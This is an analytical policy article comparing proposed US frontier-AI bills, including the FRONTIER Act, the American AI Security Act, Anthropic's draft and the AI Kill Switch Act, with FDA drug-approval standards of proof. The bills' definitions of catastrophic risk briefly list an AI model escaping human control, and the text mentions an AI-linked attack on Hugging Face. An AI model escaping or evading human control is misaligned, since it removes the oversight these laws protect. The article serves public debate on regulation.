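The most detailed bill is H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon such as a virus or nerve agent, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

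All developers of such models would have to publish a report on each one, including its intended uses and any risk assessments, by the time they release it. Larger developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

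This organization would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh it, considering how likely and how large each was. The FDA similarly weighs a drug's benefit against its harm, but the drug company has to prove the benefit in trials first, whereas the bill would let the organization count benefits that are only expected.

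The risk is even harder to establish. Suppose a model will probably bring $20 billion in benefits, and the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss equals the benefits if the chance of disaster is 2 percent. An expert who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 expects a loss of $1 billion and would pass the model. Another who puts it at 1 in 20 expects a loss of $50 billion and would fail it. It may be impossible to show which estimate is right, because the disaster has never happened. The bill also does not say how to weigh deaths against money.

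Developers could release a model without waiting for the organization's verdict. The organization would report at least every six months on the developer's safeguards and policies, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about any problems. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

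The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. If he made a preliminary judgment that the risk was imminent, he could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only by making a new finding. Willful violations would be a crime, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

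The burden of proof under the FRONTIER Act would be the reverse of the one in drug law. A drug stays off the market if nobody knows whether it works, but the Act would let a developer release a model even if nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act would allow "adequate" evidence of any kind, whereas drug law uses "adequate" to describe a kind of study. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for assessments, and license applicants would have to submit their proposed tests, measurements and methods. Officials could use these powers to develop a real standard of proof, as the FDA did with its 1970 rules.

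One weakness is that developers would choose which organization to hire and might prefer a lenient one. The bill tries to discourage leniency by revoking an organization's license if models it has verified turn out to be too dangerous, unless the developer ignored its warnings. But it would protect licensed organizations from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of willful misconduct, so a careless organization would risk little beyond its license.

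### The rival bills

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again after major changes. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would check whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Gottheimer thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances for this work.

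The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. This bill is closer to drug approval than the FRONTIER Act is, because the government would examine each model in advance. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The 1938 drug law similarly let companies sell a new drug if the government didn't object in time, until Congress changed this in 1962.

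Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test for serious risks and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster about as large as those in the FRONTIER Act, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

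Amodei wrote in a June essay that a model's release should be blocked if it did not meet high standards. Under his company's draft, a model that did badly in tests could still go on sale unless the government convinced a judge that disaster was near. The draft would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one it received in June, but would require developers to prove less than the essay proposed.

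The AI Kill Switch Act deals with what happens after an AI system is released. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), large developers would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not cover a similar attack, however, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

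Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Courts usually apply such duties after harm has occurred, so this part would not by itself require proof before release.

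### Industry bodies, promises and the European law

Press reports in 2026 also described a plan for a body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. Such a body could probably hire experts more easily than a government agency. But the companies paying for it would benefit from easy tests, and copying FINRA's structure would not determine what those tests should be.

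In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and a promise to hire an auditor does not specify what the auditor must find before a model can be sold.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also lets companies release general-purpose models without prior approval. It sets extra duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test their models, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also document how they designed and trained the model, but do not have to explain how it arrives at its answers. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Act gives regulators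 more power than any American law now does, but it does not specify how strong the evidence of safety must be.

### Does any proposal match "substantial evidence"?

| Law or proposal | What someone must establish | By what evidence | Who judges it | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law | The drug is safe and has its claimed effect | For the effect, adequate and well-controlled studies | FDA | FDA |
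| June 2026 executive order | Whether the model is capable enough at cyberattacks to be "covered" | Classified tests | NSA | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Methods proposed by each verifier and accepted by the Commerce Department | A licensed private organization | Secretary of commerce, if the risk is imminent |
| American AI Security Act | Whether the model has certain dangerous abilities | The NSA's review and the developer's records | NSA | The government, unless it misses its deadline |
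| Anthropic's draft | The developer has tested for serious risks | Its own tests and outside reviews | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer can shut the system down | Rules not yet written | Department of Homeland Security | The same department, after an incident |

None of the AI proposals contains a standard of proof comparable to substantial evidence. The 1962 law specifies what the company must prove, what kind of study can prove it, and how convinced qualified experts must be. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It defines an acceptable balance of benefit and risk, but lets officials and private organizations decide what kind of study is needed and how convincing the proof must be. The other proposals mostly list dangers to look for.

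The proposals also do not require anyone to explain how a model works internally. The FRONTIER Act would give verification organizations access to a developer's systems and records, so they could include interpretability research in their methods. However, an organization could get a license without including it. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA information about a model's training. Like the manufacturing details the FDA requires for a drug, this information does not reveal how the product produces its effects.

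### The position in December 2026

Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January, but Trump remains president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, and expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

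The FRONTIER Act may also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The original would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic risk. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws and would require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. She published an outline on November 19 but had not released the new bill's text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu hoped to pass his kill switch bill before the old Congress ended.

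### Delay and established companies

Critics of AI approval worry about delay, as Peltzman did about drugs. The proposed AI reviews are short by comparison, since the FDA has 180 days to review a drug after years of trials. But if a model is competitive for only six months, a 60-day review takes up a third of that time, and a major update could start another review.

Supporters can argue that some of the benefits need not wait, because the executive order lets the government and the developer choose trusted partners to use a model early to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems. This argument holds for cybersecurity, where the same ability helps attackers and defenders, but not for someone waiting for a better medical or educational tool. A 30-day review also has limited value as proof, because testers can find dangerous abilities in that time but not problems that develop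 over months of use.

Another objection is that approval protects established companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than newcomers can. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer that it covers only a few developers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the act focuses on the handful of companies building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone.

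The exemption for small companies mostly covers the expensive duties. A small company that trained a model above the computing threshold would still have to publish reports and obey emergency orders, but it would not need a verification organization, even though its model could be just as dangerous as a large company's. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models could fall outside the law entirely, and officials would have to ask Congress to change it.

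### Political abuse

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects any agency with power over releases to favor some companies and punish others. It considers this danger especially serious for AI because models produce speech. It considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but argues that the government's informal vetting in 2026 was worse. Officials never published a standard or their reasoning, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the ban lifted. The FDA at least has to make technical decisions within limits Congress has set. Cato therefore wants Congress to create a narrow process with clear criteria and a way to appeal.

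The Fable episode supports most of this argument. Cato goes further and concludes that companies that refuse voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. Cooperating therefore seems to have given the company little protection, and the case is not evidence of what happens to companies that refuse.

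A statute also doesn't prevent every arbitrary decision. The FDA approved aducanumab on a basis its advisers had never voted on, and in 2025 its leaders began announcing policies in journal articles. But outsiders could compare those actions with the law and object, and the agency later disowned two of the articles.

The June ban could also have happened under the FRONTIER Act. The secretary could have issued a provisional order blocking Fable 5 immediately and without notice if he judged the danger too urgent to wait. Until the order became final, courts could have heard only constitutional challenges to it. The actual ban lasted 18 days, within the 45 that a provisional order allows. But the secretary would have had to state his preliminary reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and to respond within 14 days to a request to lift it.

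The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some informal pressure. But an official could claim to be acting for another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, and a court would have to decide whether the claim was genuine. Anthropic's draft offers companies more protection by requiring a judge to approve a restriction first, but this would also give a dangerous model more time to do harm while the court considered the case.

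### Undefined standards and too few judges

Cato also complains that nobody knows what would make a model safe enough to release. The history of drug law partly answers this complaint. Congress left the FDA to define an "adequate" study, which shows that a law can work even if officials fill in the standard later.

The FDA could draw on the controlled trial, which researchers already knew how to run, but AI researchers do not yet have an agreed way to show that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe, or even to rank jailbreaks by severity. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for a science that is still developing. They could begin with modest rules, such as requiring developers to set their pass marks before testing and to report every result. Drug regulators use similar rules to stop companies from choosing a favorable analysis after a trial.

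Someone must also be able to judge the results independently. Hatheway points out that most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that private companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. She contrasts this with the FDA's system. Drug companies also run or pay for most of their own trials, but the FDA sets the rules for those trials and employs enough scientists to examine the data. Hatheway proposes building similar expertise in independent institutes with their own computers and stable funding. One proposal that Federal News Network describes would give CAISI up to $155 million a year, about five times what it had received in total since 2024.
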